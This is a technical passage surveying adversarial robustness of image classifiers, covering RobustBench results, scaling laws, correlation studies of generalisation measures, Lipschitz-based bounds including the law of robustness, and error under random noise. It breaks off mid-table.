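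*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench is 75.28%, for a network with a standard accuracy (on unaltered images) of 93.6%. On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, the best network has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a standard accuracy of 78.8%. The best ordinary networks in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, so the robust networks' standard accuracy is still about 6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 12 points lower on ImageNet. The newest network in RobustBench dates from 2024, and there may be better ones that nobody has submitted.

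More computing power helps, but slowly. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it improves adversarial training less than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E$$

to the resulting losses. $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large both became. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. Guided by this formula, they trained a network on 300 million images that reached 74% under AutoAttack, a record at the time.

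The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The study's best network took a little over $10^{21}$, so the estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes that training methods stay the same.

Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. In this small study, human accuracy was also near 90%, because the attack had changed about a tenth of the images enough that the original label no longer fit. If that estimate is right, the best networks are about 15 points below the achievable accuracy on CIFAR-10, rather than the 25 points implied by a ceiling of 100%.

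*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models. Ten times as much training data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4%. The tests include standard image distortions, which are not worst-case changes, so these percentages cannot be compared with AutoAttack results.

### Eight settings and five families of measure

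Kim and colleagues varied eight training settings, all of them in common use:

- three architectures (ResNet18 and two wider networks)
- ordinary training, plain adversarial training, TRADES or MART (another variant of adversarial training)
- one or ten attack steps during training
- a standard optimiser, or one that also perturbs the weights during training
- four batch sizes
- with or without image augmentation
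- with or without extra training data
- with or without early stopping

Ordinary training involves no attack steps, so there are seven combinations of training method and number of steps. With three architectures and 64 combinations of the other settings, this makes $3 \times 7 \times 64 = 1{,}344$ networks.

They then attacked each network on its training and test images, using ten steps of PGD with $\epsilon = 8/255$. The robust generalisation gap ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but none exceeded 65% on the test images.

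The measures fall into five families. Like a generalisation bound, each measure is computed from the weights and the training images alone. Many have one version for unaltered images and another for attacked ones.

Weight norms measure the size of the network or its weights. They include the number of parameters, the path norm, the distance from initialisation and the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is central to many of the bounds.

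Margin measures describe how clearly the network prefers the correct class. If $p_j(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$, the probability margin is the average over the training set of

$$p_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} p_j(x).$$

Boundary thickness is a variant measured along the straight line from an image to an altered version that the network classifies differently. It is the length of the part of that line where the network gives the original class a probability 0 to 75 percentage points higher than the new class.

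Smoothness measures compare the network's outputs for an image and its attacked version. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Another is a local Lipschitz estimate, the change in output divided by the change in input. Lower values mean a smoother network.

Flatness measures describe how much the loss rises when the weights, rather than the image, are changed. Many researchers expect flat minima, where nearby weights do almost as well, to generalise better. Estimated sharpness is the largest rise in loss that a small change in the weights can cause. Average flatness is the mean rise in the loss on attacked images under random changes to the weights. A high value of either measure indicates a sharp minimum, despite the name "average flatness".

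Finally, the input-gradient norm is the average length of $\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$. It measures how steeply the loss changes as the image changes.

### How well the measures rank the networks

To compare a measure with the gap, Kim and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation. Take every pair of networks and check whether the one with the larger measure also has the larger gap. Then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

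$\tau$ is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. The 1,344 networks form about 900,000 pairs. Without ties, the network with the larger measure has the larger gap in about 90% of pairs when $\tau$ is 0.79, and the smaller gap in 71% of pairs when $\tau$ is −0.42.

| Measure | With the robust gap, all networks | With the robust gap, similar training loss under attack | With robust test accuracy, all networks |
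|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.03 | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| KL divergence under attack | −0.45 | −0.09 | −0.45 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| Estimated sharpness | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
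| Average flatness | −0.36 | −0.12 | −0.42 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.17 |

The number of parameters has almost no relation to the robust gap across all networks. The product of spectral norms, which dominates many theoretical bounds, correlates only weakly with the gap, and with the wrong sign. Path norm does better than its erratic behaviour in standard generalisation would suggest.

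Pooling different kinds of network can hide a relationship that holds within each kind (Simpson's paradox). The product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of a layer's summed squared weights) has a $\tau$ of only 0.18 across all networks, but 0.37 on average among networks with the same architecture. Its logarithm lies roughly between 50 and 100 for ResNet18 and between 140 and 200 for one of the wider networks, so ranking all the networks by it mostly sorts them by architecture. Boundary thickness barely correlates with the gap overall, but correlates strongly among networks trained with plain adversarial training. The researchers who proposed it tested it only on networks of that type.

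Kim and colleagues also compared networks that differ in a single setting. The correlations varied widely between comparisons, and they concluded that no measure perfectly estimates the gap. The conclusion is sound, but part of the variation comes from how few networks are compared at a time. When only the number of attack steps changes, each comparison has just two networks, so $\tau$ is either 1 or −1. Path norm, for example, has a mean $\tau$ of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.92 in this case, the spread expected from ranking 69% of the pairs correctly.

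### Why larger margins go with larger gaps

The networks with the largest margins on attacked training images had the largest robust gaps, although learning theory usually treats a large margin as a reason to expect good generalisation. Kim and colleagues conclude that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation.

Much of this correlation follows from the definition of the gap, which is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. A network's margin on an attacked image is positive exactly when it classifies the image correctly. The average margin on attacked training images is therefore close to a smoothed version of robust training accuracy, the first term in the gap.

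Suppose two networks both have a robust test accuracy of 50%, but one has a robust training accuracy of 60% and the other 100%, so their gaps are 10 and 50 points. The margin on attacked training images will almost certainly rank the gaps correctly, although it doesn't measure how either network treats new images. At the other extreme, an ordinary network has a very low margin under attack and a gap close to zero.

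To reduce this effect, Kim and colleagues grouped the networks by average loss on attacked training images. Within these groups, the correlation between margin and gap fell from 0.79 to 0.13. Most of the original correlation therefore reflected how well each network had fitted its attacked training images.

Across all the networks, larger margins went with larger robust gaps and also with higher robust test accuracy (correlation 0.60), because networks that fit no attacked training images are not robust on new ones either. But fitting attacked images too closely seems to lower robust test accuracy. The networks with high robust test accuracy had an average training loss under attack between 0.5 and 1.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% to 61% for the correct class. This agrees with experiments by Rice and colleagues, in which robust test error rose while training loss kept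 falling.

The result for smoothness has a similar explanation. KL divergence had a correlation of −0.45 with the gap, so networks whose outputs changed less under attack tended to have larger gaps. They also tended to have higher robust test accuracy, again with a correlation of −0.45. The ordinary networks probably account for much of this, since their outputs change a lot under attack and they have almost no gap. Among networks with similar training loss under attack, the correlation with the gap nearly disappears. These results are not evidence that smoothing a network makes it less robust.

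For the same reason, the gap is much easier to predict than robustness. Kim and colleagues fitted linear models that combined the training loss under attack with one other measure. For networks that fitted their attacked training images reasonably well, these models explained between 86% and 91% of the variation in the gap, depending on the second measure. When the models predicted robust test accuracy instead, the figure was between 4% and 48%.

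### Sharp minima and input gradients

Most flatness measures correlated only weakly with the robust gap, or in the opposite direction to the one expected. Among networks trained without early stopping that fitted their attacked training images well, those at sharper minima had smaller gaps. With early stopping, the correlation was close to zero. One plausible explanation is that when a network fits its training set almost perfectly, its loss is near zero and small changes in the weights raise it very little, so an overfitted network looks flat.

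One flatness measure correlated strongly with the gap, at 0.59. It is based on how much random noise the weights can tolerate before the error on attacked training images rises by 10 points. Kim and colleagues found that it mainly separates robust networks from non-robust ones. An ordinary network is already wrong on almost every attacked image, so noise can hardly raise its error. Among networks that fit the attacked images reasonably well, the correlation falls to 0.26.

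The input-gradient norm is the most interesting exception. It correlates with the robust gap at −0.42 across all networks and still at −0.35 among networks with similar training loss under attack, the strongest correlation of any measure in that group. Networks whose loss changes more steeply around the training images therefore tend to have smaller gaps.

The gradient norm seems to carry some information about the gap beyond how well the network fits. The gradient of the loss shrinks as the network becomes more certain of the correct class, so the correlation could be another effect of overfitting. In that case, the average loss on unaltered training images should also correlate with the gap, but its $\tau$ is only 0.03 among networks with similar training loss under attack. Kim and colleagues suggest using the gradient norm to improve training, but a larger norm also went with slightly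 lower robust test accuracy, so increasing it would not obviously make a network more robust.

### Stronger attacks, other networks and newer tests

All these results depend on a ten-step attack, which can miss errors that a stronger one would find. Kim and colleagues estimated that running AutoAttack on all their networks would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors. On 30 networks from RobustBench, the gap under PGD was almost proportional to the gap under AutoAttack, with two exceptions.

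The choice of attack can still change which training method looks best. *MAIR*, a software library by Kim and colleagues, lists results under both attacks. For ResNet18 without extra data or weight perturbation, the methods rank as follows:

| Training method | Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MART | 54.73% | 47.51% |
| TRADES | 53.47% | 49.45% |
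| Plain adversarial training | 52.73% | 48.67% |

MART is first under PGD and last under AutoAttack.

The 1,344 networks also share one dataset, one threat model and one broad type of architecture. Kim and colleagues therefore checked their findings on over 100 networks from RobustBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The average margins and the input-gradient norm again correlated consistently with the gap, but path norm did not, with a $\tau$ of only 0.02 on CIFAR-10. The RobustBench networks differ in many ways that they could not control for, such as activation functions and whether training stopped early.

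A correlation does not show what would happen if one deliberately changed the measure. For example, most measures of flatness predict the robust gap poorly, yet Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training methods that perturb the weights to find flatter minima do improve robustness. The penalty on correlated weights that Jin and colleagues add to adversarial training is closer to a causal test because it changes the measure directly, but a penalty can also change many other properties of a network.

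*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that a newer measure, RDI, had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with AutoAttack results, which measure robustness itself and not the robust gap. Across all 1,344 networks, the best single measures in the study by Kim and colleagues had a correlation of 0.61 with robust test accuracy, though under ten-step PGD instead of AutoAttack. But RDI was tested on only ten networks, all from RobustBench. These form 45 pairs, of which RDI ranked about 41 correctly, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.71 to 0.93. Boundary thickness also looked convincing until Kim and colleagues tested it on networks trained with other methods.

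## Lipschitz constants and the law of robustness

A correlation across hundreds of trained networks gives no guarantee about how one network will treat one image. A Lipschitz constant can. For a function $g$, it is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input,

$$L = \sup_{x\neq x'} \frac{|g(x)-g(x')|}{\|x-x'\|},$$

or in other words the steepest slope between any two points, with distances measured in the $\ell_2$ norm.

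### Margin divided by slope

A network gives each class a score and outputs the class with the highest one. Let $g$ be the score of the winning class minus the score of a rival, let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $g$, and suppose that $g(x) = m$ at some input $x$. A change of length $r$ to the input can lower $g$ by at most $Lr$, and the rival cannot win until $g$ reaches zero, so no change shorter than $m/L$ can swap the two classes. If $m = 2$ and $L = 4$, the winning class still outscores the rival after any change shorter than 0.5. With ten classes, the same calculation is repeated for each of the nine rivals, and no change shorter than the smallest result can alter the output.

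The result is a certified radius, a distance within which we can prove that no attack, known or unknown, changes the prediction. The true distance to the decision boundary may be much larger, because $g$ need not fall at its steepest slope all the way there.

The Lipschitz constant $L$ means little without the margin $m$. Multiplying all scores by ten makes both ten times as large but changes no prediction and no radius. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the ratio $m/L$, averaged over the data. This average cannot exceed the average distance to the decision boundary.

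### Fitting noise with a limited slope

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how small $L$ can be for a function that fits noisy data. They consider $n$ training examples with inputs in $d$ dimensions and labels between −1 and 1, and make three assumptions:

- The inputs are isoperimetric, which means that the values of any function with a small Lipschitz constant concentrate around their mean, as they do on a high-dimensional sphere. A mixture of such distributions is also allowed.
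- The labels are noisy, and the function fits them below the noise level. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label for a given input, and the mean squared error on the training set is at most $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$. No function can do this well on fresh data, so the function must have fitted some of the noise.
- The function belongs to a family with $p$ parameters of bounded size, and a small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly.

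With high probability over the training set, every function in the family that fits this well has

$$L \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. This is the law of robustness.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, $+1$ or $-1$, and the function has to match them exactly. If an $L$-Lipschitz function $f$ is chosen before seeing the data, isoperimetry implies that most of its values lie within a few multiples of $L/\sqrt d$ of their mean. The mean cannot be close to both $+1$ and $-1$, so for at least one of these labels, the probability that $f$ outputs it is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, ignoring constants in the exponent. About half of the training examples carry that label. Since the examples are independent, the probability that $f$ fits them all is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.

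A family with $p$ parameters contains infinitely many functions, but each is close to one of roughly $e^p$ representatives, again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits the data is then at most about

$$e^{\,p - nd/L^2},$$

which is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law.

For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is $50{,}000 \times 3{,}072$, or about 154 million. Suppose we scale the inputs so that a typical one has length 1, and ignore the noise factor and the constants. Then a network with 10 million parameters must have an $L$ of at least 3.9. With 150 million parameters, the lower bound falls to about 1.

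### Bumps on the training points

No proof could improve the rate much, because a simple construction nearly attains it. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly more than 1 apart. A function can therefore have a separate bump centred on each training point, with height equal to that point's label, that falls to zero within a distance of 0.5. The bumps do not overlap, and the slope is never more than 2. Each bump takes $d$ parameters for its position and one for its height, so the function needs $n(d+1)$ parameters, or about 154 million for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

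With only 10 million parameters, there are about 200 per training point. In this case, Bubeck and Sellke project the inputs onto a fixed subspace with about that many dimensions. The projection multiplies distances by $\sqrt{200/3072}$, or about 0.26, so the bumps have to be 3.9 times as steep, the same factor as in the law.

The bump function fits the training set perfectly and has a small Lipschitz constant, but it is useless for prediction. A fresh input also lies more than 1 from every training point, so the function outputs 0 there, whatever the correct label.

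### How much the law demands of a real network

The constant factors in the bound matter a great deal. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives explicit ones, though they are not optimised. For a network with 10 million parameters and data like CIFAR-10 with an isoperimetry constant of 1, the resulting lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most about 0.004, compared with 3.9 when the constant factors are ignored. Any function whose outputs differ by 0.01 between two points on the unit sphere has a Lipschitz constant larger than 0.004.

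Even a limit of 3.9 would still allow robustness. If the score lies between −1 and 1, an $L$ of 3.9 gives a certified radius of up to 0.26, about a quarter of the length of a typical input. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 changes each colour value by up to 8/255, which moves an image by about 6% of its length if a typical value is 0.5. The comparison is rough, because images vary much more in some directions than in others, but it suggests that the law alone does not explain why networks of this size fail against such attacks.

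The noise factor weakens the requirement further. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets are mislabelled or inaccurate. If 3.3% of $\pm1$ labels are flipped at random, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.13. For a perfect fit, $\epsilon/\sigma$ is then 0.36, which reduces 3.9 to 1.4. Without noise the law gives no lower bound, since the family might contain a smooth function that is right everywhere. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the training error falls below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke connect this with the finding by Rice and colleagues that early stopping improves adversarially trained networks.

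The right value of $d$ for images is also unclear. Images probably lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with this effective dimension. They make what they call a highly speculative comparison with adversarially trained networks for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the predicted number of parameters, $nd$, is between about 1 and 9 million. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Only the larger of these two sizes falls within the predicted range, towards its lower end.

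For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predicted that good robust networks would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of 2021 had 100 million to a billion. Their prediction assumes that the effective dimension $d$ is about two orders of magnitude below the 200,000 or so values in an image. They also cite an estimate of only about 40, though they caution that data spread over a small surface can behave as if it had more dimensions. With $d$ at 40 and $n$ the number of training images, $nd$ would be about 560 million, within the range of networks that existed. Because the prediction depends so heavily on the choice of $d$, comparing it with existing networks is hardly a test of the law.

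### Necessary size and the average distance

Under the law's assumptions, size is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Peter reports that Bombari and colleagues found that models with random hidden features stay non-robust at any size. In a second model, which approximates very wide networks, they found that a parameter count of order $nd$ was enough for robustness. Training a large network and compressing it into a small one does not help, because the small network belongs to a family with few parameters and the law applies to it directly.

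The limit on the parameters' size also matters, because without it a single real number with enough digits could encode a whole list of functions, and counting parameters would be meaningless.

$L$ is also an imperfect measure of robustness because it is the steepest slope anywhere. If the bumps in the construction are 0.01 wide, the slope reaches 100, but a typical fresh input is more than 1 away from the nearest steep region. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. A network can therefore be robust on typical inputs even if its Lipschitz constant is large.

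This raises the question of whether a small network could fit the noise and keep all its steep regions far from typical inputs. Von Berg and colleagues prove that it cannot, for classifiers from a finite family. They define $p$ as the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which plays the part of the parameter count. Suppose that $p \ge n$, the inputs are isoperimetric, and the training error is at least $\epsilon$ below the lowest test error in the family. Under mild conditions on the shape of the decision regions, the average distance to the decision boundary is then at most of order

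$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

as long as this exceeds a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$.

Suppose half of the training examples are labelled "no" at random, and a classifier answers "no" only in a tiny region around each of them. In the full 3,072 dimensions, a fresh input is about 1.4 from the nearest region. If the classifier stores the examples in only 200 dimensions, each region becomes a long tube through the other dimensions, and the nearest tube is about 0.3 away. A classifier that memorises noise with too few parameters must therefore have wrong answers close to almost every input.

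Von Berg and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they fitted at least 99% of the training labels. Wider networks had a larger average distance to the boundary, consistent with the theorem, and this distance tracked test accuracy better than the usual weight norms did. But they measured the distance with an attack, which can only overestimate it. The fully connected networks also reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

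### Data without isoperimetry

Nobody knows whether the distribution of photographs is isoperimetric. Wu and colleagues assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. The values of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can then vary by about $L$ instead of $L/\sqrt d$, so the factor $d$ disappears from the law. They also prove a bound that holds for any function, however many parameters it has. Among $n$ points in a $d$-dimensional ball, many have a neighbour within about $n^{-1/d}$. If two points this close have noisy labels that differ by a fixed amount, fitting both requires a Lipschitz constant of about $n^{1/d}$.

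For CIFAR-10, the three bounds are as follows, leaving out constants and noise factors.

| Bound on $L$ | Inputs | 10 million parameters | 150 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | isoperimetric | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| $\sqrt{n/p}$ | anywhere in the ball | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| $n^{1/d}$ | anywhere in the ball | 1.004 | 1.004 |

Wu and colleagues conclude from the last bound that very large training sets hurt robustness. For images this is not a practical concern, because $n^{1/d}$, like the $n^{-1/d}$ in Chu's bound, barely changes with $n$. The effect matters only when $d$ is small or $n$ is exponentially large in $d$.

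They also note that networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, which suggests that a parameter count of order $n$ may be enough. That would be consistent with the second bound, but equally with the original law if the effective dimension is low. Peter relaxes isoperimetry less drastically and keeps the original rate. Among other things, he allows distributions with heavier tails and dependent training examples. He also reports that in 2026 Shmalo proved an earlier conjecture about two-layer networks, up to a logarithmic factor, for a large family of activation functions and with no limit on the size of the weights.

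### From the training set to fresh inputs

The law relates training error to $L$, whereas robustness in practice means low robust error on fresh inputs. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between the law and this robust error "a fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies it for the squared loss.

Suppose that a function has a mean squared error of $\hat R$ on the training set, and an adversary can move each input by up to $\rho$. The output then changes by at most $L\rho$, so the robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho)^2$. On fresh data, the loss of any function is at least $\sigma^2$, even without an adversary. Hence

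$$\text{robust generalisation gap} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho\big)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, a perfect fit and $\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.09 if $L = 4$ and at least 0.24 if $L = 1$. The smoother function has the larger guaranteed gap because smoothness lowers its loss around the training points but cannot remove the noise from fresh labels. As with the networks of Kim and colleagues, a large gap does not by itself mean that the function is fragile.

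More and colleagues combine this inequality with bounds on Rademacher complexity and again find that $L$ must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$. When they consider only functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on $\rho$. This second result requires $\epsilon$ to exceed a constant times $n^{-1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996 and $\epsilon$ can't exceed 1, so the result applies to such images only if an unspecified constant in the proof is below about one half. Most of the problem is still open, because the bounds don't involve the number of parameters and the paper reports no experiments.

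In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) bound the error under attack without using $L$. They assume that the inputs have a density on the cube $[0,1]^d$ that is bounded above and below, and that each label is a smooth function of the input plus normal noise. They consider every method whose output is within $\delta$ of each training label. Without an adversary, exact fitting does not worsen the best possible rate of convergence, because a method can follow the smooth function almost everywhere and jump to the noisy labels only at the training points.

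An adversary can exploit these jumps. If the input can move by $r$, the adversary looks for the training point within $r$ that has the largest noise and moves the input there. Compared with the best unrestricted method, this adds a term to the error under attack, of order

$$\int \mathbb E \max_{i:\,\|X_i - x\|\le r} \big(|\xi_i| - \delta\big)_+^2 \, dx,$$

where $\xi_i$ is the noise in the label of training input $X_i$ and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The damage disappears if $\delta$ is large enough, so a method that leaves some of the noise unfitted can still be optimal.

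More data makes the problem worse. In one dimension with $r = 0.01$, a typical input has about two training points within distance $r$ when $n = 100$, and the larger of their noise terms averages about 1.1 standard deviations. When $n = 10{,}000$, it has about 200 such points, and the largest noise term is about 3 standard deviations. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.

Some researchers have suggested that fitting the training data exactly may be a key reason deep networks are fragile. For images, this explanation is hard to believe as stated. Even in 15 dimensions, if 50,000 training points are evenly spread and each coordinate can change by up to 8/255, the expected number of training points within reach of a new input is less than one trillionth. A network can still memorise noise in ways that affect distant inputs, as Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier does, but the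 damage then depends on the network as well as on exact fitting.

### Measuring the slope of a network

Certifying a radius for a real network requires an upper bound on $L$. Von Berg and colleagues note that computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for all networks. The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms, since each layer can stretch a difference by at most its norm and the common activation functions do not stretch differences.

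This bound can be extremely loose, because it multiplies the layers' largest stretches even when they occur in different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 10, so the bound for the pair is 100, but together they leave every non-negative input unchanged and have a Lipschitz constant of 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the bound is $10^{20}$, and the true constant is still 1. Optimisation methods give tighter bounds but need more computation. Networks built on self-attention, which include most language models, may have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

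A certificate for one image needs only the steepest slope in its neighbourhood, which is often much lower than the global one. In 2018, Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, a score based on an estimate of this slope. The method samples random points around the image, records the largest gradients, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient in the neighbourhood. The score is the margin divided by this estimate. Unlike a certified radius, it can be too large, because the sample may miss the steepest point.

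Goodfellow objected in the same year that CLEVER overestimates robustness when a network's gradients are uninformative. For example, if a network first rounds its inputs, its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimated slope is zero and the score is infinite, even though a small change to the input that crosses a jump can alter the prediction.

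### Networks with a built-in limit

One can build a network whose $L$ cannot exceed a chosen value, instead of measuring $L$ after training. If every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1, the whole network's Lipschitz constant is also at most 1, and margins translate directly into certified radii. Parseval networks (2017) keep their weight matrices close to matrices that preserve length. Lipschitz-margin training (2018) instead encourages margins larger than the upper bound on $L$ times a desired radius.

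In principle, the Lipschitz constraint does not reduce accuracy. For any two-class classifier with a well-behaved boundary, the score can be the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score never changes faster than the input moves, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and it gives the same answers as the original classifier. The certified radius is then exactly the distance to the boundary. Any loss of accuracy must come from the layers available or from the training.

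Training is still demanding. A change of 8/255 in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 1.74, so with $L = 1$ the score difference, or margin, must be at least 1.74 to guarantee that no such change alters the predicted class. The margins of two images from different classes can add up to at most the distance between the images. Limiting each layer's norm may also leave the network's actual slope far below 1, which makes large margins harder to reach.

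More and colleagues describe constrained networks as an active route to certified robustness and note that recent work aims to make them more expressive. In 2026, von Berg and colleagues still left training directly for a large distance to the boundary, or for a large ratio of margin to slope, to future research because both quantities are so hard to compute.

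## Error under random noise as a measure of robustness

Error under random noise is easier to measure than a Lipschitz constant or the distance to the decision boundary, which are both hard to compute for a deep network. It can be estimated by adding noise to an image a few thousand times, running the network on every copy and counting the mistakes. The noise is usually Gaussian with scale $\sigma$, meaning that an independent normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to each colour value. Noisy images also form their own data distribution, so held-out estimates and ordinary generalisation bounds apply to the errors on them. It is less clear how much an average over random changes reveals about the worst change.

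### From an error rate to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect, given how often networks err in noise. They start from a classifier with a flat decision boundary at distance $d$ from an image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and in any single direction Gaussian noise is a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error rate in noise is therefore $\mu = 1-\Phi(d/\sigma)$, which gives

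$$d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

With an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The formula for this distance does not include the number of dimensions $n$, but the length of the noise depends on $n$ and is typically $\sigma\sqrt n$. In three dimensions that is about 0.17, so the nearest error is farther away than a typical noisy point. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error.

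The formula assumes a flat decision boundary, but neural networks have curved ones, so Ford and colleagues tested it on five networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise scale at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to what the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

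They also drew two flat slices through the input space, each containing a clean image, an error found with noise, and an error found by an attack aimed at the same wrong class. The decision boundary looks almost straight in both.

| | CIFAR-10 image | ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|
| Noise scale $\sigma$ | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Noisy copies assigned to the wrong class | 0.21% | 0.1% |
| Predicted distance to that class | 0.081 | 0.246 |
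| Distance found by the attack | 0.159 | 0.189 |

The CIFAR-10 figures do not quite agree. By the formula, an error rate of 0.21% gives a distance of 0.115, while a distance of 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of about 2.1%, so either the 0.21% or the 0.081 is probably a misprint. Either way, the attack may have missed a closer error. A missed error cannot explain the ImageNet result, where the attack found an error closer than predicted, so the boundary there must bend towards the image. An attack that could target any class found an error only 0.024 away. A flat boundary at that distance would have turned 38% of the noisy copies into errors of that kind.

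### The isoperimetric limit for noisy images

Part of the argument needs no assumption about the boundary. It applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Fawzi and colleagues used for image generators, to the noise around a single image. Suppose that the error set has probability $\mu$, below one half. Expanding it by $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ in every direction then raises its probability to at least one half. So at least half of the noisy images have an error within

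$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

The same expression is an upper limit, for every classifier, on the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error. For that distance to be at least 0.5 at $\sigma = 0.1$, a classifier must misclassify at most 3 in 10 million noisy images. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance for the five networks, using 1,000 noisy copies per image and a 200-step attack on each copy, and found it close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distance mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

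The theorem concerns noisy images, but an adversary usually starts from a clean one. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ puts almost all copies at a distance close to 5.54, and about 1% of them land beyond 5.71. The median noisy copy is about 0.16 from an error, within the limit of 0.23, but the clean image is 5.71 away. Only the experiment gives evidence that noise predicts the distance from a clean image to an error.

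Ford and colleagues recommend noise as a quick check on proposed defences. They tested several defences that other researchers had already broken. These had seemed to work only because they left the attack without useful gradients, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. Still, the check can mislead in both directions. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes but did no better in noise, and training on noise can improve accuracy in noise while leaving a network defenceless against strong attacks.

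Errors on noisy images are also hard to remove. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise of scales up to 0.15. It reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images but only 77.5% on test images with the same noise. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap for attacked images.

### Random changes ten times as large

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that networks easily fooled by small adversarial changes are remarkably stable under much larger random ones. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a German traffic sign dataset into two-class problems and trained a network on each. For every image, they computed the direction in which the loss rises fastest and found the smallest step along it that changed the network's answer. They then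 tried 2,000 random changes, up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as that step, and recorded whether any fooled the network. They ran the same test on two pretrained ImageNet networks, using random changes up to 10 times as long as the step.

| Length relative to the attack | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet (two networks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
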